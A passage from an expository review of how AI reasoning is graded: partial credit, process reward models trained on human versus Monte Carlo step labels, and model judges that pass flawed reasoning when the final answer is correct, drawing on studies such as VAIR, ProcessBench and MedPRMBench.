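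One problem asked for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which could mean derivatives with respect to N or to log N. The graders accepted either, as long as the response stated its choice and kept to it. They could not have applied this rule from the final formula alone, because the choice appears in the working.

The graders accept different notation and other valid derivations. They don't penalize an error that the model explicitly corrects, but they do penalize an unresolved contradiction in a necessary argument. They give no credit for a correct formula without the derivation that the question asked for.

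### Partial credit and errors carried forward

A *PHYRD* problem usually has four or five parts, and each part scores 1 or 0. Of 315 responses to one set of problems, 182 (58%) were correct in every part and another 78 missed only one. Each model got between 80% and 88% of the parts right on average, so scoring only whole problems would hide how close many of the failed responses were to being fully correct.

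Gull and colleagues give half credit for an answer when only some of the requested values are right. They also measure how many of the reference solution's intermediate values appear in a response. For the four lowest-scoring models, wrong answers still contained 46% to 59% of those values, and chance matches would account for at most 17.5%. (MedThink-Bench's count of necessary steps similarly gives credit for partly correct reasoning behind a wrong answer.)

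Matching values can be too harsh, because one early slip changes every number that depends on it. Examiners often use a rule called *error carried forward* to avoid this. They deduct the mark where the error occurs, then mark later steps as if the wrong value were right. Xie and colleagues' judge works in much the same way, evaluating each step as if all earlier steps were correct.

Suppose a child weighs 18 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, given as a syrup containing 24 mg per millilitre. The correct volume is 11.25 mL. Two models each make one mistake, and each line of working is worth one mark.

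| | Slip in the last line | Slip in the first line |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of drug | 18 × 15 = 270 mg | 18 × 15 = **280 mg** |
| Volume of syrup | 270 / 24 = 11.25 mL | 280 / 24 = 11.67 mL |
| Stated answer | **112.5 mL** | 11.67 mL |
| Marks if every value must match | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Marks with errors carried forward | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Dose given | Ten times too large | 4% too large |

Carrying errors forward is fairer to the second model, which used the right method throughout. But neither set of marks reflects the danger to the child. The first response's derivation is correct until its last line, but that line alone could cause a serious overdose.

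Whether a sound trace should earn credit therefore depends on why the answer was marked wrong and what the score is for. If the checker or the answer key was wrong, the evaluator should correct the answer score, because partial credit would still penalise a correct response. If the model made a real slip, credit for the reasoning is useful to a teacher or to a developer deciding what to fix. The first model above needs a check on its output rather than more training in pharmacology. But anyone deciding whether the model is safe to use for dosing should count the response as a failure, however good its reasoning.

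## Process reward models on the disagreement cases

A process reward model scores every step, so it should be able to catch a correct answer with flawed reasoning. How well it does this depends largely on how its training steps were labeled. Human annotators judge the step itself, but many developers use a cheaper method that labels a step by whether the final answers it leads to are correct.

### Training on human labels

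Lightman and colleagues published their human step labels as a dataset called PRM800K, and other groups have since trained many PRMs on it. The procedure has four stages:

1. People label each step of a solution as correct or wrong, up to the first error.
2. The developer takes an existing language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score.
3. At the end of each step, the model has read the question and the solution so far, and it outputs a probability *r* that the step is correct.
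4. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is −log *r* for a step labelled correct and −log(1 − *r*) for a step labelled wrong. A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 on a correct step and 2.30 on a wrong one.

In the circle example from the first section, a person would mark "The area is 2πr" as wrong even though the response reaches the correct answer, 4π. The process reward model would therefore learn to give that step a low score.

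### Monte Carlo labels

A *Monte Carlo label* needs an answer key but no human labeller. To label the third step of a solution, the developer gives a language model the question and the first three steps, has it finish the solution several times, and checks the final answers. A "hard" label counts the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that do.

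Hard labels can easily mark a wrong step as correct, because only one of its eight continuations has to succeed. If each continuation succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Chance that the step gets the label "correct" |
|---|---|
| 2% | 15% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

Suppose a step is labeled "correct" when at least one of eight sampled continuations reaches the right answer. A wrong step from which each continuation succeeds 20% of the time will then be labeled "correct" 83% of the time. On a question with four options, guessing alone gives each continuation a 25% chance of success, which raises the figure to 90%.

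Continuations can also succeed because the model notices the mistake and fixes it, or because the mistake doesn't change the answer. In the circle problem, a continuation gets 4π whether it keeps the wrong formula or corrects it. All eight continuations would normally succeed, so the wrong step would get a perfect score even with a soft label.

On hard problems, the opposite error happens, and correct steps are labeled "wrong". If continuations from a correct step succeed only 5% of the time, all eight will fail 66% of the time, giving the step that label. A stricter threshold makes this worse. If a step needs four successes out of eight to pass, a wrong step with a 20% success rate passes only 6% of the time, but a correct step with a 30% success rate fails 81% of the time.

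In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team tried thresholds from one to seven successes out of eight and got the best results with one. They also point out that a model trained on Monte Carlo labels learns to predict future success rather than to judge the current step. Once a response has stated its answer, there is nothing left to continue, so the Monte Carlo label for the last step is the same as the answer score.

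Monte Carlo labels often disagree with human ones. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) had seven Qwen models write continuations for solutions from PRM800K. The resulting hard labels matched the human labels on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Using a larger model didn't help. Labels from a 32-billion-parameter model matched on 63.1% of steps, compared with 65.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Stronger models may be better at finishing a sound solution, but they also recover better from a wrong step.

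### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on four sets of labels. One was Math-Shepherd, a public dataset with Monte Carlo labels, and another was PRM800K. The team made the other two by labelling its own 860,000 solutions, once by the Monte Carlo method and once with a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

They tested each PRM in two ways. The first was best-of-8 selection on questions from seven benchmarks, scored by the final answer alone. The second was ProcessBench, the set of human-labelled solutions described earlier. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often the PRM finds the first wrong step in a flawed solution, and how often it passes a sound one.

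| Training labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (the team's own) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three rows are in opposite orders on the two tests. The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third as much data, but the worst of the three at best-of-8. The Math-Shepherd model came last on both tests, so this reversal is not a general rule. Only one point separates the three models at best-of-8, and none of them beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2. The safer conclusion is that best-of-8 barely distinguishes between models that differ by 16 points on ProcessBench.

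The PRM trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels made both of the errors that the arithmetic above predicts. On OlympiadBench, it found the first wrong step in only 12.7% of flawed solutions and passed only 41.3% of sound ones. The PRM trained on human labels found the first wrong step in 35.7% of flawed solutions and passed 87.3% of sound ones.

### Why best-of-N selection rewards a lenient grader

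Suppose a model writes eight responses to each of 100 questions. For 60 questions, at least one response has the correct answer and sound reasoning. For another 15, exactly one response has the correct answer, but its reasoning is flawed. For the remaining 25, every answer is wrong.

A grader that ignores the reasoning but always recognises a correct answer scores 75. A grader that detects every flaw in the reasoning scores 60 on the first group. On the next 15 questions it rejects all eight responses and has to choose at random, which adds about 2 points, for a total of 62. It scores 13 points lower than the first grader even though it is better at judging reasoning. A developer who tunes a PRM to do well at best-of-N is therefore partly training it to overlook flawed reasoning.

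Zhang and colleagues found signs that this had happened to existing PRMs. Under the product and lowest-score rules, a solution's lowest-scoring step has the most effect on its overall score. For four public models (both versions of EurusPRM, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), that step was the final one in more than 40% of responses. If the lowest scores were spread evenly across the steps of ten-step solutions, the figure would be 10%. The final step usually contains the answer, so these models seem to rely heavily on the answer. Part of the pattern could arise without such reliance, because a PRM that reads everything written so far should also give a low score to a last step that follows an earlier error.

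### Finding errors behind correct answers

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Zhang and colleagues measured how often eleven PRMs found the error in these solutions. Averaged over the four question sets, the team's two final models found it 53.9% (7 billion parameters) and 58.1% (72 billion) of the time, and the other nine PRMs found it between 3.8% and 38.2% of the time. These averages give a quarter of the weight to GSM8K, which has only seven such solutions. Pooling all 521 gives about 56% and 66% for the team's models and between 4% and 33% for the others.

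A low rate could mean that a PRM is misled by the correct answer, or that it is bad at finding errors in general. Comparing these solutions with all the flawed solutions in ProcessBench helps separate these explanations. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of all flawed solutions in which the PRM found the first error, and the second is the share for flawed solutions with correct answers.

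| Training labels | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 18.9% / 9.6% | 7.4% / 4.3% | 4.0% / 1.2% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 48.0% / 50.0% | 35.7% / 31.7% | 29.8% / 28.2% |
| The team's final 7B model | 68.0% / 68.1% | 55.7% / 48.4% | 55.2% / 56.0% |
| The team's final 72B model | 74.2% / 76.6% | 67.9% / 62.7% | 64.8% / 64.5% |

The error detection rate of the model trained on Monte Carlo labels falls by 40% to 70% when the final answer is correct, while that of the model trained on human labels barely changes. Both started from the same base model, so the difference must come from the training data. It is what one would expect if Monte Carlo labels train a PRM not to flag errors that still lead to a correct answer. But the datasets also contain different solutions, so the labels may not account for all of the difference.

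### Filtering out unreliable labels

Much of the advantage of the Qwen team's final models comes from *consensus filtering*. The team labelled every solution with both the Monte Carlo method and a model judge, then kept only those where the two methods agreed on the location of the first error. In a trial on the 860,000 solutions, the filter kept about 40%. A PRM trained on those did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. The team trained the final models on the 1.5 million solutions left after filtering 3 million.

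Filtering mostly removes responses with correct answers and flawed reasoning from the training data instead of relabelling them. In the circle example, the Monte Carlo method would find no error but a competent judge would reject the formula, so the response would be dropped. Such a response stays in the data with the right label only if all eight continuations from the wrong step fail, which happens 17% of the time when each has a 20% chance of success. The final models must have learned to spot these errors largely from solutions in which similar errors led to wrong answers.

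Xie, Xu and their colleagues use a model judge to filter out successful continuations in which a later step corrects the step being labelled. This raised their PRM's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. Further rounds of training, in which the PRM revised labels that it strongly disagreed with, raised it to 57.4. In one solution, the PRM trained on unfiltered labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. After filtering and retraining, the step's score was 35.8. The filter wouldn't help with the circle problem, though, because a continuation can reach 4π without correcting anything.

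### PRISM and over-crediting

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that PRMs become too lenient even when trained on human labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because a single wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. A PRM trained on mostly correct steps can keep its penalty low by giving high scores to anything plausible, which they call over-crediting.

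Their main example is the Qwen team's final 7B model. On PRMBench, which tests for nine kinds of reasoning error, it accepted 95.4% of correct steps but also 69.3% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B, a generative reward model, doesn't share this bias toward accepting steps. It accepted only 26.1% of wrong steps but rejected nearly half of the correct ones.

Their remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of possible next steps for the same partial solution, one correct and one wrong. The penalty is −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ is the score of the correct step, *r*₂ is the score of the wrong one, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. The PRM can reduce this penalty only by scoring the correct step higher than the wrong one, so giving both a high score doesn't help.

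PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers made more by using a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step. For example, a step that states the root of a quadratic equation before the simplification may be true, but it skips the derivation. These added pairs train the PRM to reject unjustified jumps, like the "miracle steps" that Mang and colleagues found in solutions with correct answers.

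PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. The evidence that label balance causes over-crediting is weaker. The Qwen model learned mainly from the team's filtered data, which may have a different balance from PRM800K. When Agrawal and colleagues trained it further on the expanded data with the ordinary penalty, it still accepted 67.0% of wrong steps. If that data was balanced, as matched pairs would be, balance alone doesn't fix the problem.

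The paper also proves a limit on best-of-N selection. Suppose a share *p* of responses are good, whether that means a correct answer or sound reasoning, and a grader accepts all of them and a share α of the bad ones. As N grows, the chance that the selected response is good approaches *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)α). With *p* = 30%, the limit is 68% when α = 20% and 90% when α = 5%. The paper concludes that rejecting good responses merely slows the approach to the limit, but this is true only if the grader never accepts a bad one. If the grader with α = 20% also rejected 30% of good responses, the limit would fall from 68% to 60%.

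### Clinical errors in MedPRMBench

Most PRM tests use mathematics. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a medical test, *MedPRMBench*, by having language models plant errors in correct reasoning traces for 6,500 questions. Physicians then reviewed the labels. On a sample of 5,763 steps, two physicians working independently agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a step was wrong (kappa 0.69).

The benchmark has 14 types of error. Some add something false or unsupported, such as an invented finding, a changed number, an overconfident claim or a distracting detail. Others leave out a safety check, a prerequisite step or a possible diagnosis. The rest include contradictions, circular arguments, reversed cause and effect, and disregard for the patient's circumstances. In one trace, the model invents a blood test result for AFP, a tumour marker, relies on it in two later steps, and still reaches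 the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma.

The main score, PRMScore, averages how well a grader identifies wrong steps and how well it identifies correct ones. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 general and medical models prompted as judges, at 75.4. An existing medical PRM scored only 56.1; it caught 83.8% of wrong steps but also rejected many correct ones. A PRM the researchers trained on 6,870 separate questions of the same kind scored 86.6, caught 75.7% of wrong steps, and raised a false alarm on only 2.0% of the error-free traces. This PRM had an advantage because the same process produced the errors in its training data and in the test.

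Its detection rate varied widely by type of error:

| Error | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|
| Changed number | 97.5% |
| Dismissed alternatives | 96.8% |
| Distracting detail | 95.5% |
| Missing safety check | 68.8% |
| False medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

Omissions are hard to catch because every sentence that remains may be true. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) also reports this weakness in a PRM, which recognised missing steps behind correct answers only 49% of the time. However, including traces with missing safety checks in the medical PRM's training data raised its detection of these omissions by 20 points, compared with including the same number of other traces.

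The benchmark's closest match to the disagreement cases is a set of 700 traces with mild planted errors that left the answer unchanged. Eight of nine leading models scored lower on these traces than on the full test. The average drop was only 1.5 points, and may be partly due to the errors being mild.

PRMs trained on mathematics transferred poorly to medicine. The best of them caught 31.7% of the wrong steps in MedPRMBench. The medical PRM transferred better to mathematics, scoring 55.3 on ProcessBench, close to the 56.5 of the Qwen team's model trained on PRM800K.

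Even so, using the medical PRM to pick the best of 64 responses did worse than a majority vote in five of six settings. Weighting the votes by its scores improved on the plain vote in all six, but by at most 1.1 points.

### Newer process reward models

Recent PRMs find more errors and need fewer step labels. It is less clear how much they have improved at detecting flawed reasoning behind correct answers, because overall ProcessBench scores combine those cases with wrong answers. Some new designs also build in the assumption that a correct answer implies sound reasoning.

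One of these is CRM, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues designed to connect each step score to the final result (*Linking Process to Outcome*, 2025). CRM estimates the chance that each step is the first to go wrong, and multiplies the chances of avoiding an error to get the probability of a correct answer. Its training treats a correct answer as meaning that no step went wrong. Training on the circumference response would therefore teach CRM that every step in it was fine.

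Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, make a similar assumption but acknowledge that correct answers with flawed reasoning violate it. Their method, LCA, needs no step labels or continuations. The PRM estimates the probability of an error at each point in the solution, and LCA averages these estimates, giving more weight to the higher ones. Training then compares the average with whether the final answer was wrong. A false formula that happens to work on one problem will usually fail on others, so the PRM can still learn to score it as an error.

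With the same solutions and base model, LCA scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for Monte Carlo labels and 38.1 for the next best method. It still scored well below PRMs trained on human labels. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues replaced the final-answer label with a label for whether the whole solution was sound, derived from PRM800K's human step labels. LCA then nearly matched a PRM trained on every step label. This suggests that much of the shortfall from training on final answers comes from what the label measures, and less from having only one label per solution.

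*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* trains a PRM to estimate both the chance that a step introduces an error and the chance that it repairs an earlier one, so a correct answer need not mean that every step was right. Training on both step labels and final answers gave a best-of-N accuracy of 74.4% and a ProcessBench score of 65.8. Without the step labels, the PRM was much worse at finding errors, with a ProcessBench score of 56.2, but best-of-N accuracy was almost unchanged at 74.2%. The Qwen study also found that best-of-N accuracy changed little when the ability to find errors fell sharply.

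In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkPRM, a generative reward model that checks every step. They had another model write the training examples and kept only those whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. With a thousand examples, covering about 8,000 step labels, ThinkPRM beat an ordinary process reward model trained on all of PRM800K.

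A looser filter kept any example whose verdict on the last step matched whether the final answer was correct. It let through 128,000 examples, compared with 65,000 for the step-by-step filter, but the resulting PRM was substantially worse at guiding a model to correct answers on MATH problems. So checking the training examples step by step can improve the answer score too.

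## Model judges and the pull of a correct answer

A model judge can grade a solution without checking its reasoning. It can solve the problem itself, compare its answer with the response's, and pass the response if they match. For the circumference response in the first section, such a judge would work out πr² = 4π, find 4π at the end of the trace, and give full marks to a solution that uses the wrong formula.

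The shortcut is hard to notice because it usually produces the right grade. Suppose a test has 100 sound solutions with correct answers, 90 flawed solutions with wrong answers, and 10 flawed solutions with correct answers. A judge that only compares answers grades 190 of the 200 solutions correctly and catches 90% of the flawed ones. The only sign that it doesn't assess the reasoning is that it misgrades all 10 flawed solutions with correct answers.

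*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tests judges on a large set of cases where the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed, called Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR). The researchers use the term *answer confirmation bias* for the tendency to pass flawed reasoning because its answer is right.

### How the VAIR study worked

The researchers took problems with known good solutions from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench and planted one of four flaws in each solution or question, leaving the final answer unchanged. One problem asks how far apart Henry's two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip if he stops first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. A full solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then 15 from 40 to get 25. The missing-reasoning example below is from the paper, and the others apply the paper's other changes to the same problem.

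| Flaw | Example | Solutions in VAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The question no longer gives the second stop's position, but the solution still subtracts 15. | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | The solution subtracts 15 from 40 before working out where the 40 comes from. | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | The solution goes from "40 miles left" straight to "so 25 miles between the stops". | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | The distance must be 25 because only 25 fits the structure of the trip. | 256 |

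One control set paired sound reasoning with correct answers, and another paired flawed reasoning with wrong answers. Each had 861 solutions. A judge that only compares answers would do well on both sets.

Nine models graded all three sets and also solved the original problems. They were OpenAI's o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6; Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro; and DeepSeek-R1. The models graded each solution from 0 to 3. The researchers counted a grade as right if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got anything less, so a judge got credit for noticing a flaw even if it deducted only one point.

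The researchers also recruited 195 US adults with at least a high school education. Each solved three GSM8K problems and graded nine solutions to other problems using the same rubric. Participants received a 10-cent bonus for every correct item.

### Results for models and people

| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grading sound reasoning with a correct answer | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
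| Grading flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% to 99.9% | 80.3% |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a correct answer (VAIR) | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

On VAIR, o1 scored lowest, at 25.2%. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, DeepSeek-R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. Even Fable 5 gave full marks to a sixth of the flawed solutions, although it could solve almost all the problems. Low effort doesn't explain the failures, since the models wrote more when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems.

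People's scores fell by only about 6 percentage points from solving to VAIR grading, but they weren't better graders than the best models. They deducted marks from 16.9% of sound solutions, and harsh marking also catches more flaws. Subtracting that false-alarm rate from their VAIR score leaves 58 points. The same calculation gives at least 74 for Fable 5, at least 69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at most 48 for GPT-5. People also had an easier set of problems, because the models also graded solutions to MATH problems and did worse on those.

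These results affect the correction formula from the section on scoring. Suppose 20% of correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, and a judge catches 51.6% of those, as GPT-5 did, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The judge will flag 14.3% of the correct answers. If the evaluator used the 97.4% detection rate measured on wrong answers, the formula would estimate that only 10% of correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, half the real figure.

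### Which flaws judges miss

The nine models usually caught circular reasoning, but many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. The researchers also tested open models, whose internal workings they could examine, and published exact rates for three of them.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100% |
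| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

Process reward models had the same weakness. An appendix reports results for the Qwen team's two final models, GenPRM-7B, and Jev, which returns a probability for each allowed grade instead of writing text. They graded between 41.6% and 67.8% of the VAIR solutions correctly. They caught 74% to 91% of the circular solutions but only 18% to 49% of those with a missing step. When the Qwen 7B model missed a flaw, its lowest step score was typically above 0.8, as it was for sound solutions.

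The researchers suggest two causes. A PRM may score each step largely on its own and so miss how the step fits into the argument. Monte Carlo labels may also lead it to penalize gaps too little, because a strong model usually fills them when it continues the solution.

The correct answer may have little to do with the PRMs' failures. The Qwen 7B model caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. On ProcessBench's MATH problems, though, it found the first error equally often whether the final answer was right or wrong. Models had made those errors naturally, while the flaws in VAIR are largely omissions and disorder. The type of flaw could therefore account for most of the drop.

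### Evidence that the answer sways the verdict

The comparison for model judges has the same problem, because the wrong-answer control contains ordinary mistakes, such as 18,000 − 3,000 = 12,000, which are easier to spot than a missing line. The researchers therefore looked for more direct evidence that correct answers influence the verdicts.

They first had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the judges' reasoning, or a summary of it where a company doesn't release the full text. Haiku recorded whether each judge had solved the problem independently or followed the solution step by step, and whether it had missed the flaw, excused it or penalised it. On VAIR solutions, the judges often solved the problem first, then missed the flaw or excused it. DeepSeek-R1, grading the solution that jumps from 40 miles to 25, identified the missing subtraction but concluded that the student must have done it mentally.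 Judges rarely made such excuses when the answer was wrong.

These classifications are rough, since Haiku's label for the judge's method matched the human coders' in 73 of 100 transcripts, a kappa of about 0.45. The human coders found independent solving in only 38 of the 100, so judges can pass flawed reasoning even when they appear to check it line by line. A transcript also may not show what determined the verdict.

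Next, the researchers trained linear probes on four open models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They trained each probe on sound solutions that the judge had passed and flawed ones it had rejected. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe told new examples of these two kinds apart with up to 89% accuracy, but it was wrong more than half the time on flawed solutions that the judge had passed.

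The researchers conclude that a correct answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of validity. But in the probe's training examples, every sound solution had passed and every flawed one had failed, so the probe may have learned only to predict the verdict. If so, it would always fail when the verdict was wrong.

A second probe avoids this problem because its training also included the flawed solutions that had passed. In the main text, this probe's accuracy on those solutions is near chance for GPT-oss-20B. In an appendix, however, a probe trained on the same three groups classified 84.0% of shuffled solutions as flawed, while the judge rejected only 22.8%. If both figures cover the same mix of solutions, the probe must have correctly classified at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the judge passed. That is hard to reconcile with near-chance accuracy, so the probe results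 don't show what the judge represents internally.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the final answer while leaving the flaw in place. The researchers took flawed solutions that each judge had passed and increased the final answer by 1. They recorded the judge's activations at the wrong answer, then substituted them at the position of the correct answer while the judge read the original solution. The text still contained the correct answer, but the judge processed it as the wrong one. The table shows how often the verdict changed from correct to incorrect.

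| Judge | Wrong answer written in the text | Activations replaced in every layer | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

So the answer affected the verdict for all four types of flaw. This doesn't show that the judges would have noticed the flaws if the answer hadn't been correct, because a solution with a wrong answer deserves rejection whatever its reasoning. In one transcript after the substitution, GPT-oss-20B rejected an empty argument only because a coefficient in the answer was 22 instead of 21. Answer matching also can't explain every failure, because Qwen3-4B still passed about half of the solutions when a wrong answer was written in the text.

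### Whether the planted flaws deserve a lower grade

Some of the judges' failures are debatable. GPT-5.4 gave full marks to a shuffled solution after commenting that its order was "not ideal" but that it contained no real logical flaw. A teacher might agree, since all the calculations were there and correct. But the judges' prompt included a worked example in which a solution with steps in the wrong order got only 1 out of 3.

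The case against skipped steps is even weaker. The prompt's rubric listed "logical leaps" as a significant error, but none of its worked examples received a low grade for a missing step. People graded these solutions at close to chance level, so about half the time they thought the shortened version deserved full marks. Most shuffled and shortened solutions would pass under the rule Yeadon and colleagues used in physics, which counts only false statements as errors.

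The missing-premise solutions are a better test, because nobody can derive an answer from a number the question doesn't give. GPT-oss-20B accepted 32% of them and Qwen3-235B accepted 27%. This flaw also resembles a dangerous one in medicine, where an AI suggestion cited an electrical muscle test that wasn't in the patient's file.

All four flaws are artificial, and the problems are no harder than school competition mathematics. The judge models could solve nearly all of the problems, so they nearly always had a correct answer to compare. A judge that can't solve a research problem has no answer of its own to match, which should weaken this bias but would also make the steps harder to check.

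### The earlier tests of fallacy oversight

Two years earlier, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had described a similar bias in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They called it *fallacy oversight*, which they defined as ignoring logical errors in the steps and attending only to whether the result is correct. In their example, two responses reach the conclusion that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, one because 0.8 is greater than 0.11 and the other because 3.8 "has fewer digits".

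Their test used 500 math and science questions, each with two responses that reached the correct answer, one better than the other. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better response to make its logic chaotic, so a judge that detected the flaw should have preferred the other response. The six judges scored between 0.917 and 0.985. The paper calls this score a "robustness rate", which for most other biases means the share of verdicts that stayed the same, but its appendix counts a changed verdict as correct in this test. The judges therefore apparently detected the broken reasoning more than 90% of the time.

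Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran the test in October 2026 and shuffled the order of the responses. Five judges released in 2026 reacted correctly 89% to 97% of the time. After allowing for verdicts that change by chance, they overlooked between 2 flaws in 100 (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 10 in 100 (Gemini 3.8 Flash). GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked 35, and GPT-4o, from 2024, overlooked 1. The newer judges had therefore not improved on the best older one. Eight decision models of the same type as Jev overlooked between 1 and 12.

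These results look much better than the VAIR ones, probably for two reasons. Chaotic logic is a blatant flaw, and judges also caught most of the circular arguments in VAIR. The test also has judges compare two responses with the same answer, so they can't choose the better one by checking the answer. Pairwise comparison may reduce the pull of a correct answer, but it shows only which response a judge prefers, and both may be flawed.

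### Over-valued answers in physics exams

Judges also give too much credit for correct answers when they grade real students' work. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 mark 520 handwritten submissions from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad selection and a university course in quantum mechanics. (This is a different team from the Pathak group behind the rubric scores described earlier.) GPT-5.5 had the official solutions and detailed marking rules, and its total scores correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97.

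Total scores can agree well even when the marks for individual parts don't. The researchers list six recurring sources of disagreement. One is that answers that looked correct sometimes got too much credit despite serious errors in the reasoning, though the researchers don't report how often this happened. In the first round, GPT-5.5's marks exceeded the examiners' most on questions that asked for a written explanation, by 13.3% of the available marks. The excess was under 5% for numerical questions and derivations. Some of the excess came from another source on the list, giving partial credit to plausible but worthless work.

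GPT-5.5 could also give credit for sound working behind a wrong final answer. One candidate derived the right expression but made a factor-of-two error when copying it into the answer box. GPT-5.5 found the derivation and gave full marks, as the examiners had.

### When the reasoning sways the grade for the answer

Reasoning also influences how model judges score the final answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges only whether an answer was correct, first without the reasoning trace and then with it. The judges had no answer key and gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning of their own. The small model Qwen3-8B had correctly answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

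| Judge | Answers passed without the trace | Answers passed with the trace | Verdicts that were right without the trace | Verdicts that were right with the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |

Fluent explanations persuaded the weak judge to accept 86% of wrong answers, up from half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the traces to find errors, and its overall accuracy improved, but it also rejected 44% of correct answers, up from 9%. Some of those answers may have had flawed reasoning behind them. Tu and colleagues point out that a judge should still accept such answers when it is judging only whether they are right. Strong judges could be persuaded too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces, every judge accepted more answers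 after reading them.

Irrelevant text could also change the verdict. In a follow-up experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of each trace. The share of answers that GPT-4o passed fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same. When the statements were placed at the end of the trace instead, the share fell only to 39.2%.

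If one judge sees the whole response and gives both grades, each grade can therefore affect the other, and the judge will report fewer disagreements than there are. An evaluator with an answer key can have a program grade the answer, so that the reasoning doesn't affect the answer score, but it is harder to keep the answer from affecting the reasoning score.

### Remedies

None of these studies tested the obvious remedy, which is to hide the final answer from whoever grades the reasoning. The VAIR researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, which gives the judge a new reason to reject the solution. Hiding the answer might do little on short problems, because the last line of working often contains it. A capable judge could also solve the problem itself and compare intermediate results. A direct test would remove every statement of the answer from the VAIR solutions, then measure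 how many more flaws judges found.

Instructions to check every step are not enough to stop judges from passing flawed solutions. The main VAIR prompt included instructions to grade step by step and strictly on the validity of the reasoning. A shorter prompt for the open models also required them to reject a solution with logical gaps "even if their final numerical answer happens to match the right answer". Judges passed many flawed solutions under both prompts. The study did not test judges without such instructions, so the instructions may have helped somewhat.

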